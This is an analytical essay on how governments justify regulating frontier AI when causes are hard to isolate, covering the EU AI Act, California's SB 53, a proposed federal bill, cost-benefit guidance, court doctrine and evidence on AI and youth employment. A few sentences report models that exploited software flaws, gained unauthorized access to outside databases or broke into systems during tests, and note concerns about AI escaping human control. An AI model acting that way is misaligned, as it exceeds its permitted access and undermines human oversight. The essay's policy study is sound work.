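# Justifying government intervention in frontier AI when cause and effect are hard to isolate

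## What has to be justified, and what makes it difficult

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Since 2025, the few companies that develop these models have come under binding rules in the European Union and several American states. The rules cover testing, disclosure, incident reporting and audits.

An intervention is a binding government measure that changes what AI developers or users may or must do. Governments usually justify one with a causal account, a statement of what causes a harm and how the intervention would reduce it. The account is sometimes short, as it is for the EU ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence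 pushback* (2026). The images are the harm, so taking these systems off the market removes one source of it.

The harms that lawmakers fear most from frontier AI involve a longer chain of causes, and in their gravest form they have not happened, though smaller versions have. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. People dispute whether such incidents are early stages of something much worse. The question is therefore whether a government may restrict or burden frontier AI when it cannot show each step that leads to the harm and what the rule will change.

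### An example rule and the two claims inside it

Suppose a rule requires any developer who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power to test it for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. That amount is a compute threshold, the level of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. Dangerous capabilities might include breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. The rule requires only testing, so a developer who finds something alarming and releases the model anyway has still complied. A stricter version would add a duty to act on the results.

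Anyone who defends this rule makes two causal claims. The first is that AI causes a harm. This requires that large training runs produce dangerous capabilities, that release lets somebody use them (or lets the model itself do damage), and that the damage would not have happened anyway. The second is that the rule reduces the harm. This requires that the tests find a capability when it is there, that somebody then repairs, guards or withholds the model, and that this changes the outcome. Evidence for one claim may not support the other. For example, a government could prove that a model had guided an attack and still not know whether testing would have caught the problem.

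Both claims depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the event or rule in question, and nobody observes that. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a required test detects the danger in 80 per cent of dangerous models headed for release, developers act on 80 per cent of those findings, and their action prevents the harm in 80 per cent of those cases. This process then prevents harm in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of cases. If half of the developers would have run the same test without any rule, the rule accounts for only about 26 per cent. Nobody knows the real percentages, and the calculation assumes that developers, users and rivals behave as they did before the rule.

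### Complex systems

Measurement can often supply a missing percentage. The deeper worry about frontier AI is that the percentages may change too quickly to measure. People usually express this worry by calling frontier AI and the society around it a complex system, meaning one with many interacting parts whose overall behaviour is hard to infer from the parts.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic definition of a complex system as one with many parts "that interact in a non-simple way". He wrote that even for someone who understands each part and how the parts affect one another, it is "not a trivial matter" to work out how the whole behaves. Insect colonies, cities and financial markets are familiar examples. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) applies this definition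 to AI. Its example is the foundation model, a general model on which many other products run. A minor defect in the model can surface in all those products at once, so failures that look separate may share a source.

Simon calls the inference "not trivial", which is a much weaker claim than "impossible". Kolt and colleagues also grant that the properties they describe vary a great deal between kinds of AI, and that a system with few connections to others probably poses less severe risks. A government that cites complexity therefore still has to say which interactions prevent the inference.

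Complex is also different from complicated. *Supplementary Guide*, which Bicket, Christie and colleagues wrote to help British officials evaluate policy, repeats a well-known comparison in which following a recipe is simple, sending a rocket to the moon is complicated, and raising a child is complex. A rocket has a vast number of parts, but engineers can specify each one and work out how they will behave together. A child reacts to the parents' method, and the next child reacts differently. A data centre is complicated in this sense, but an AI model is complex once millions of people use it and adjust to it.

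Five further terms describe what goes on inside complex systems, and each makes trouble for the example rule in its own way.

A *non-linear* effect is not proportional to its cause. Bicket and colleagues mention a weight-loss programme that worked when it ran for six weeks but had little effect when it ran for three. In AI, the textbook case is training loss, a score of how badly a model predicts its data. Loss *L* is proportional to *C*^(−α), where *C* is the computation the developer uses and α is a positive constant. If α were 0.05, doubling the computation would cut the loss by about 3.4 per cent, and each further doubling would cut the remaining loss by the same percentage.

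That curve is smooth, but what a model can do at a given loss is much harder to foresee. This is an example of *emergence*, the appearance of properties in the whole that are hard to predict from the parts. A queue is an everyday case, since people form one without anybody designing it. Kolt and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its structure resembled that of earlier models, but at its larger size it could learn a new task from a few demonstrations. The example rule therefore sets its threshold on an input (computation) from which nobody can infer the output that creates the danger (capability). Testers may also not think to look for an ability that no earlier model had.

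A *feedback loop* is a chain in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. In a stampede, one person's panic spreads through the crowd, and the crowd's panic makes that person panic more. Sweating weakens its cause by cooling an overheated body. Developers train AI models on internet text that earlier models produced, so errors can compound from one generation to the next. Kolt and colleagues expect new loops where developers use AI models to judge the safety of other AI models. If the tests under the example rule depended on such judges, every test could miss a blind spot that the judge and the model share.

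*Path dependence* means that later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events, even small ones. A person's lifelong health, for example, depends partly on their parents' diet and the conditions at their birth. Laws are also path dependent. Singer and colleagues expect California's first choices in carrying out its frontier AI law, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports, to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. *Lock-in* is the extreme case of path dependence, in which a state of affairs has become too hard to leave, whether or not it is the best available.

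*Deep uncertainty*, finally, is a situation in which the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Bicket and colleagues give the example of climate policy, where one camp blames profligacy, another blames a lack of global planning, and a third sees scaremongering. Each view is partly true, and new facts rarely change the minds of the people who hold it. The AI debate is similarly split. Kolt and colleagues observe that some participants treat AI as a highly consequential software product, and others as a transformation of society with unprecedented risks. The two groups will interpret the same test result differently. Forecasts do badly even when people agree on how to measure progress. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Earlier models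 had solved 2 per cent of them, but in late 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25 per cent.

### The law in December 2026

Legislators have acted in spite of all this, though their laws differ in how much causal knowledge they presuppose.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the example rule. Under Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore "systemic risk", once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend that figure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of such models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also notify the Commission and report incidents,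 and providers of every general-purpose model must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

These duties began on 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (The much-discussed postponement of the Act concerns "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital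 Omnibus* (2026) makes clear.)

The Act's definition of systemic risk covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Kolt and colleagues object that this largely ignores the unpredictable, cascading risks of a complex system. This is a reasonable objection to the definition but a weaker one to the testing duty, because that duty applies to any model above the threshold before anyone has foreseen a particular harm from it.

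California chose a lighter burden with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), now in its second year, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes the same two duties, and an Illinois law, SB 315, will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes all three laws. Singer and colleagues explain the logic of SB 53 through an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating early may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 responds by making companies produce evidence that later, stricter laws could draw on.

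At the federal level, the United States has no comparable statute. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. The order is voluntary, so it is not an intervention in the sense above. The Commerce Department did intervene that month, when it used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading developer, to suspend access to its newest models on national security grounds. The government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who find this style of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

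The outgoing Congress declined to restrict AI, but the next one may pass a statute. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and plan to introduce many AI bills from January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July. It would cover developers who train models above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its requirements include incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).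 One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that it would not override stricter state laws. A rival bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

The obstacle is President Donald Trump, who has said that regulation could slow the country in its race with China and who can veto any bill, as McQue (2026) points out in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*. According to Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stricter rules, an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.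 Some common ground exists. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters that he hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk.

### Four answers

Four answers to the question recur in these laws and the disputes over them. One is to *show the cause first*, which means the government must establish the harm and the remedy before it burdens anyone. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act follows this approach, since the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before suspending a model. Another is to *hold back*, because a rule has costs and side effects that are also hard to foresee. Trump's remarks about the race with China are a political version of this argument.

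Kolt and colleagues argue that governments should *act early*, on limited information. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing a border does the most good before anyone knows much about the disease and little once it has spread. The remaining answer is to *build the capacity to act later*. The government now puts its effort into evidence, auditors and legal powers, and perhaps into triggers, which are conditions set in advance that, when met, start a review or a new obligation. People who give this answer emphasize option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. SB 53 mostly belongs here. The example rule partly fits both of these last two answers, because it burdens developers before anyone has proved the harm, and its test results would be evidence that a later government could use in deciding what to do.

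## The causal account that guidance, courts and politics demand

Officials, judges and politicians all want a causal account of a policy, but they differ over how detailed it must be and how much evidence it needs. Officials follow written guidance when they analyse the policy, judges apply legal tests to it, and politicians have to explain it to voters. Only the judges can strike down a rule that lacks a causal account. People who want a government to show the cause first often talk as though one standard of proof applied everywhere.

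### Official guidance

British, American and EU officials receive broadly similar instructions. They are to describe a problem, explain why markets or existing laws will not solve it, and compare the costs and benefits of several options against a baseline, the future they expect without the new measure. The usual reason for intervening is a market failure, in which people trading freely produce a bad result for society. Frontier AI is a textbook example because a developer collects the revenue from releasing a model, but strangers bear most of the damage if someone uses it to attack a hospital.

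In Britain the instructions come from the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to comparing options before a decision. The guide does not set the government's objectives or make its decisions, as the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* points out. Under the current edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), officials weigh effects they cannot express in money alongside those they can, and consider how far the results might differ from what they expect.

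The Treasury has also reduced the weight of the benefit-cost ratio (total benefits divided by total costs). Its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* rejects fixed pass marks for the ratio and accepts that a project with a ratio below one is not automatically poor value. Officials now need a better theory of change, a step-by-step statement of how a measure leads to its intended result, according to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*. These changes suit the example rule, because its steps are easy to write down even though nobody can price its benefits with confidence.

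A companion guide, the Magenta Book, covers how to evaluate whether a policy worked. Its complexity supplement, by Bicket and colleagues, advises officials to treat an early map of causes as a "theory to be tested" and revise it as information arrives. Where officials cannot isolate a policy's effect, it advises them to ask whether the policy contributed to the outcome alongside other causes. The findings may be patterns and possible scenarios rather than a clear verdict on whether the policy worked.

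One of the supplement's cases shows why. Evaluators compared people who had received new funding with people who had not, and found no significant difference. They later realized that the second group had received other kinds of support. It would be easy to make the same mistake with the example rule. If developers just below the threshold copied the tests that larger rivals must run, comparing the two groups would show little effect even though the rule had improved both.

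Bicket and colleagues still recommend experiments where evaluators can isolate one standard element in a stable setting. Researchers could, for instance, train a hidden ability into some models and see which tests find it. Where evaluators can't do this, the supplement suggests building a computer model of what would have happened without the policy, or comparing many cases to find which combinations of conditions lead to success. Comparison works poorly with fewer than five or ten cases, a serious limit in an industry with so few leading developers. Contribution analysis is more promising. Evaluators check each step of the theory of change and look for rival explanations. Developers keep records of tests and release decisions, so an evaluator with access could check the early steps even if nobody can measure the last one.

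The British government has since revised the Magenta Book. According to Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book*, the 2026 edition has an annex on "test and learn", where officials repeatedly adjust a measure before attempting a full assessment of its impact.

American agencies work under Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, still applies it (*Executive Order Submissions Under Review*, 2026). An agency must identify the problem, including any market failure, and may regulate only after a reasoned finding that the benefits justify the costs. Rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year receive the closest analysis.

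The detailed method is in Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version now applies. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to reinstate the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), and OMB did so the following month, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

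Under the 2003 circular, an agency must explain how the actions a rule requires would lead to the expected benefits. The circular gives the example of extra safety equipment reducing safety risks. The agency may use more than one baseline if the choice of baseline makes a large difference. When it cannot put a value on a benefit, it can use a break-even analysis to work out how large the benefit would have to be to cover the rule's costs.

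For the example rule, let *C* be the yearly cost of the rule, *H* the cost of the harm, *p* the yearly chance of the harm without the rule, and *r* the share of cases that the rule prevents. The rule pays for itself when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. Suppose that *C* is $100 million and *H* is $20 billion, and take the 26 per cent from the earlier made-up calculation as *r*. Then *p* must exceed 100 million ÷ (0.26 × 20 billion), or about 1.9 per cent. Officials can then judge whether the yearly chance of an attack is plausibly above 1.9 per cent instead of having to forecast it, but estimating *r* still requires most of the causal account.

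A good analysis may no longer be enough to justify a rule. The White House order also requires an agency proposing a regulation to offset its cost and identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this in effect replaces the benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs and savings. If so, an agency could prove that AI testing prevents disasters and still have to find ten other rules to cut. However, the order exempts national security regulations, which gives agencies a reason to present AI rules as security measures.

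Agencies can also cite uncertainty as a reason to leave benefits out. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the illness and death that its air pollution rules avoid, because it thought the figures conveyed too much certainty. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that the agency will still quantify the reductions in emissions, and that the Clean Air Act never made its rules depend on comparing costs with benefits. The EPA has a point about false precision, but when an agency prices only the costs, readers have no dollar figure to weigh against them. This would hurt a rule against rare AI disasters more than a rule against soot.

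The European Commission's Better Regulation Guidelines (2021) set seven questions for an impact assessment, the analysis that accompanies a major proposal. They include what the problem is, why the EU should be the one to act, and how officials will monitor the result. Officials must also identify the "drivers" behind the problem, and a Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft assessment.

Under this guidance, officials should set out their causal model and its uncertainties explicitly, but the model need not be simple. The guidance binds officials much more than legislatures. Congress and the California legislature can pass a statute without any benefit-cost analysis, and the European Parliament and the Council of member states can amend a Commission proposal without a new impact assessment. Most binding law on frontier AI has come from legislatures, so the guidance, which contains the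 most detailed demand for a causal account, has had the least influence on that law.

### Courts

Neither executive order gives anyone a right to enforce it in court. When someone challenges an agency's regulation, American judges use a looser test, whose leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Regulators had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically, and expected airbags in about 60 per cent of new cars. The carmakers instead planned automatic belts for about 99 per cent of them, mostly a kind that owners could permanently detach. A new administration then dropped the requirement, saying nobody could be sure the belts would save lives.

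The Supreme Court overturned that decision. It held that an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and that this agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. The Court accepted that data often fail to settle a question and that regulators must then use judgement, but it did not accept uncertainty as a reason in itself. An agency that wanted to repeal an AI testing rule because the rule's effects were unclear would have to explain its decision as fully as an agency that wanted to adopt one.

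Congress can ask for more in a particular statute. In the *Benzene* case (1980), the workplace safety agency had cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. The leading opinion read the statute as requiring the agency to find a "significant risk" at existing levels before it acted. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer would plainly not be significant, and a one-in-a-thousand chance might well be. The agency could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. (Four years earlier, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, an appeals court had let the EPA restrict leaded petrol on suggestive evidence.)

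The *Benzene* requirement concerns the size of a risk, and an agency could meet it without knowing exactly how the chemical damages cells. It would still be hard to meet for AI, because nobody has decades of exposure records from which to calculate the odds. The requirement also comes from one statute, so a future AI law would impose a similar one only if Congress chose similar words, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have done by limiting the emergency power to an "imminent catastrophic risk".

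Statutes usually face a much weaker test. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A state legislature that passed the example rule could probably defend it on that basis.

Laws that restrict speech are the exception, because courts demand stronger proof of causation for them. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state admitted that it could not show a "direct causal link" between the games and harm to children. Its studies found correlations and small effects, and one of its own experts had found similar effects from cartoons. The ruling comes closest to the strict standard that critics of AI regulation sometimes say the law applies in general. That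 standard would matter if a government restricted what a model may say, or perhaps if it banned the publication of a model's code. Disclosure rules may also be open to challenge on speech grounds. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they handle controversial content. A duty to run tests should be safer from such challenges than a duty to publish opinions about risk, because it regulates conduct.

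*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, where they used to accept an agency's reasonable reading. The Supreme Court left the *State Farm* test in place, so agencies need clearer authority than before but no more causal evidence. An agency that based the example rule on an old consumer protection law could lose even with perfect evidence. A statute that expressly gave the agency the power to set testing standards would largely solve this problem.

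EU judges have upheld action on incomplete evidence. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a drug company challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster. Governments feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people, although the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to human health. The court upheld the ban under the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before proof is complete. But it held that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, must have as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and must give reasons if they depart from their experts' advice.

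The risk from a model that has already broken into a computer system during a test would probably count as more than hypothetical under *Pfizer*, but a risk that rests only on an argument about future models might not.

### Politics

Voters and journalists impose no formal test, but they are the most likely to want a simple cause. The political scientist Deborah Stone explained why in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), arguing that people treat a bad situation as a matter for government once they see it as the result of human action rather than fate. She sorted causal stories into four types by whether someone acted deliberately and whether that person intended the consequences. The same AI-assisted cyberattack could fit all four.

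| Stone's type | Deliberate action? | Intended consequences? | A description of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | No | No | The model gained an ability that nobody could have foreseen |
| Intentional | Yes | Yes | Criminals chose to use the model as a weapon |
| Inadvertent | Yes | No | The developer released the model without testing it properly |
| Mechanical | No | Yes | An AI agent carried out a plan that its operator had set in motion |

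Each description assigns responsibility differently. Supporters of the example rule need the inadvertent version because it makes the developer the one who should have acted. Developers would prefer the intentional version, which directs attention to the police. Both can be true, so facts about the attack may not be enough to choose between them. Stone also observed that complex explanations do badly in politics because they offer nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene.

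The economist George Yarrow thinks that this preference for simple stories produces bad policy. *Complex systems, simple stories and corrupted economics* (Yarrow, 2024) lists the usual features of such stories. They follow a single chain of events, leave out or exaggerate much of what matters, and centre on a few heroes and villains whose problems end in success or failure. They miss everything that happens elsewhere in the system at the same time. An earlier essay, *Dysfunctions in economic policymaking* (Yarrow, 2014), gives the example of a price cap. The cap changes the price immediately and visibly, but suppliers may later lower the quality of the product or invest less in it, and the quantity sold may rise or fall depending on how much market power they had.

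Yarrow supports his case mainly with observations from Adam Smith, J. K. Galbraith and other well-known writers. These show that the complaint is old, but they do not measure how often simple stories mislead governments. He also goes too far in calling policy narratives "invariably works of fiction", because some simple stories are true, such as "smoking causes lung cancer, so discourage smoking". His criticism applies equally to opponents of regulation. The claim that AI rules will hand victory to China also follows one chain of events, with a hero and a villain.

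Yarrow accepts that a policy will always be far simpler than the system it governs, and quotes the mathematician Christopher Zeeman's phrase "complexity in, simplicity out". A system's complexity is therefore a better objection to a simple explanation of it than to a simple rule for it. A speed limit, for example, is a simple rule for traffic that is hard to predict.

In *The Politics of Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2016), the political scientist Paul Cairney argues that policymakers can attend to only a tiny share of the issues for which they are responsible. They cope by relying on trusted sources and clear goals, and also on emotion and habit. A minister will probably not read a diagram with forty feedback loops. Cairney also separates uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about the world, from ambiguity, in which people understand the same problem in different ways. More evidence reduces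 uncertainty but may not reduce ambiguity, which is why the two camps in the AI debate can draw opposite lessons from the same test result.

A simple account also has a democratic advantage, because outsiders can check it. If a government claims that tests find dangerous capabilities and that developers then fix them, a journalist can ask how many tests found something and what the developers did next. When the justification is a model with a hundred interacting variables, few people outside the team that built it can challenge it, and the team can explain almost any result by adjusting a variable. Yarrow himself warns that economists sometimes treat a complicated model as a sign of expertise while leaving out large parts of the system. It is probably best to publish a short causal chain with a list of what it omits.

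### The causal reasoning in three AI decisions

The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act, published in April 2021, contains the fullest official causal account. It begins with features of AI systems, such as opacity, dependence on data and the capacity to change after release. These make it hard to see why a system reached a decision, so victims cannot prove a violation and regulators cannot enforce existing law. People then lose trust in AI, and companies hesitate to use it. The Commission considered options ranging from a voluntary label to a law for all AI systems, and chose binding duties for "high-risk" uses and voluntary codes for the rest.

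The assessment was much more precise about costs than about benefits. It estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. It had no comparable figure for the injuries and rights violations the law would prevent. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first draft and approved a revised one.

However, the Commission's proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added them during negotiations, after systems such as ChatGPT had appeared, without an impact assessment of similar depth. The part of the AI Act that most resembles the example rule therefore never went through the analysis that the EU's guidelines describe. This does not make it unlawful, because in *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), a case about firearms, the EU's highest court held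 that legislators can do without an impact assessment if they have enough other information to judge whether a measure is proportionate.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a causal argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety protocols and keep the ability to shut a model down. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's target. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and wanted rules that drew on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

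Newsom was right that training cost and computation are imperfect guides to danger. But a rule that misses some dangerous models can still be useful for the ones it covers, just as a law on heavy lorries is useful even though cars also kill people. His warning of a "false sense of security" was also a causal claim about how the public would react. He offered no evidence for it in the veto message, even though he asked the bill's supporters for that kind of proof.

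A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also relies on a compute threshold. In the law's findings, the legislature made a more modest causal claim. It described a "concern" that advanced systems could enable hacking or biological attacks, or escape human control, but did not assert that they will. It noted that leading developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily but that the quality varies. It also conceded that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary, which addresses Newsom's earlier objection. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so the legislature had to argue only that the state would know more with mandatory publication and incident reports than without them.

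### The example rule as a causal chain

The example rule claims more than that, because its purpose is to prevent harm. Written out in full, its causal account has six links.

| Link | What must be true | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The threshold covers most models with dangerous capabilities | A smaller, specialized model has the same abilities |
| 2 | Tests reveal the capability before release | Testers do not look for it, or fail to draw it out |
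| **3 (weakest)** | **The developer repairs, guards or withholds the model** | **The developer releases it anyway, which the rule allows** |
| 4 | This keeps the capability from people who would misuse it, and stops the model from doing damage itself | Users get around the safeguards, or thieves copy the model |
| 5 | Those people cannot get the same help elsewhere | A rival's model offers it |
| 6 | Fewer or less damaging attacks follow | The attacks would have failed in any case |

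Link 3 is the weakest, even though there may be less evidence for links 2 and 5. Better research could strengthen or refute those two, but nothing in the rule makes link 3 happen. A developer may hold a model back because it fears lawsuits or angry customers, but it also has a strong reason to release the model, especially if a competitor is about to launch one. The seatbelt regulators in *State Farm* had the same problem. They left the choice to carmakers and assumed they would choose airbags, but the carmakers chose detachable belts.

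The stricter version of the rule, which requires acting on the results, would repair link 3. It would also be more expensive and harder to defend, since regulators would be blocking a release based on a test that may be wrong. A cheaper addition is a duty to send the results to a regulator, who could at least ask questions before the release. Reporting would also give the rule a second justification with a much shorter chain, in which developers run the tests, the government receives the results, and officials learn from them. Auditors could check each step within a year. But a government that relied on this chain alone would have to defend the rule as a way of learning about AI, and could not promise that it would prevent any attacks.

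## Why the harms of frontier AI are hard to trace to a cause

Several links in the example rule's chain are claims that one thing changes another, for instance that a model helps attackers or that withholding it prevents attacks. Statisticians have an exact notation for such claims. Let *Y* be an outcome, say the number of successful attacks on hospitals in one year. *Y*(1) is the number if a developer releases a certain model, and *Y*(0) is the number in the same year if the developer withholds it. The causal effect of the release is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). If 12 attacks would succeed with the release and 9 without it, the effect is 3 attacks. The developer can't both release and withhold the model, so one of the two numbers is always a counterfactual.

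Researchers get around this by comparing groups. They take one group that received a treatment (whatever they are studying) and another that did not, and use the untreated group's outcome in place of the missing *Y*(0). The difference they observe is a sum:

observed difference = effect on the treated group + difference that would have existed anyway

If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, the last term is zero on average. Otherwise, the term can be nonzero because of a confounder, which is something that affects the outcome and also tends to go with the treatment.

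An experiment needs a comparison group that resembles the treated one. The treatment must not affect the comparison group (no spillover) and must stay the same throughout, and there must be enough events to tell an effect from luck. A trial of a blood pressure pill usually meets all four conditions, but each is hard to meet when studying frontier AI.

### Young workers and the missing comparison group

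Employment is a good test case because economists have far more data on jobs than on AI-assisted attacks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the other three. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

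This calculation uses the less exposed jobs to supply *Y*(0) for the exposed ones, which works only if the two would have moved together without AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt this assumption, which is that the jobs AI can do are mostly jobs people can do from home. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both counts, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. Remote work could hurt young people by itself, because new employees are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home.

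Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much an outcome changed in more exposed and less exposed jobs. When they estimated the effects separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either AI exposure or remote-work exposure was associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. For remote work, that increase is the difference between a construction carpenter and a financial analyst. When they estimated both effects together, the remote-work effect persisted, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also favours the remote-work explanation. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior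 share was already about five points below its 2019 level in all four countries when ChatGPT came out. New York Federal Reserve economists likewise found, in Liberty Street Economics, that youth unemployment began to rise before AI spread widely.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result when they added remote work to their own analysis. The table compares employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth. The ranges are calculated from their published standard errors.

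| What the analysis holds constant | Gap (percentage points) | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| Both of these and exposure to interest rates | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Controlling for remote work makes little difference to the gap, but controlling for the share of graduates halves it. It is hard to know which estimate is better. If the pandemic damaged the education of people who were then students, the graduate share is a confounder and the smaller estimate is better. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so graduate jobs may be shrinking because of AI. Controlling for the graduate share would then remove part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

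Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that remote work does not predict the pattern they found, in which the losses fall on the young and on jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. They are right about automation, but Lambert and Schindler's remote-work explanation does predict losses among the young, since it depends on supervision and learning. Their explanation also doesn't account for why, among jobs that are hard to do from home, young people's employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, as it is for bank tellers and receptionists.

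Two other facts make the 19 per cent figure less certain. First, exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, so some of the fall reversed the boom. Most of that reversal was over by November 2022, however, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues count only the decline after that date. Second, from 2022 to 2024 the gap was 2.2 points in a large national government survey, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their results descriptive and do not claim to have estimated AI's causal effect.

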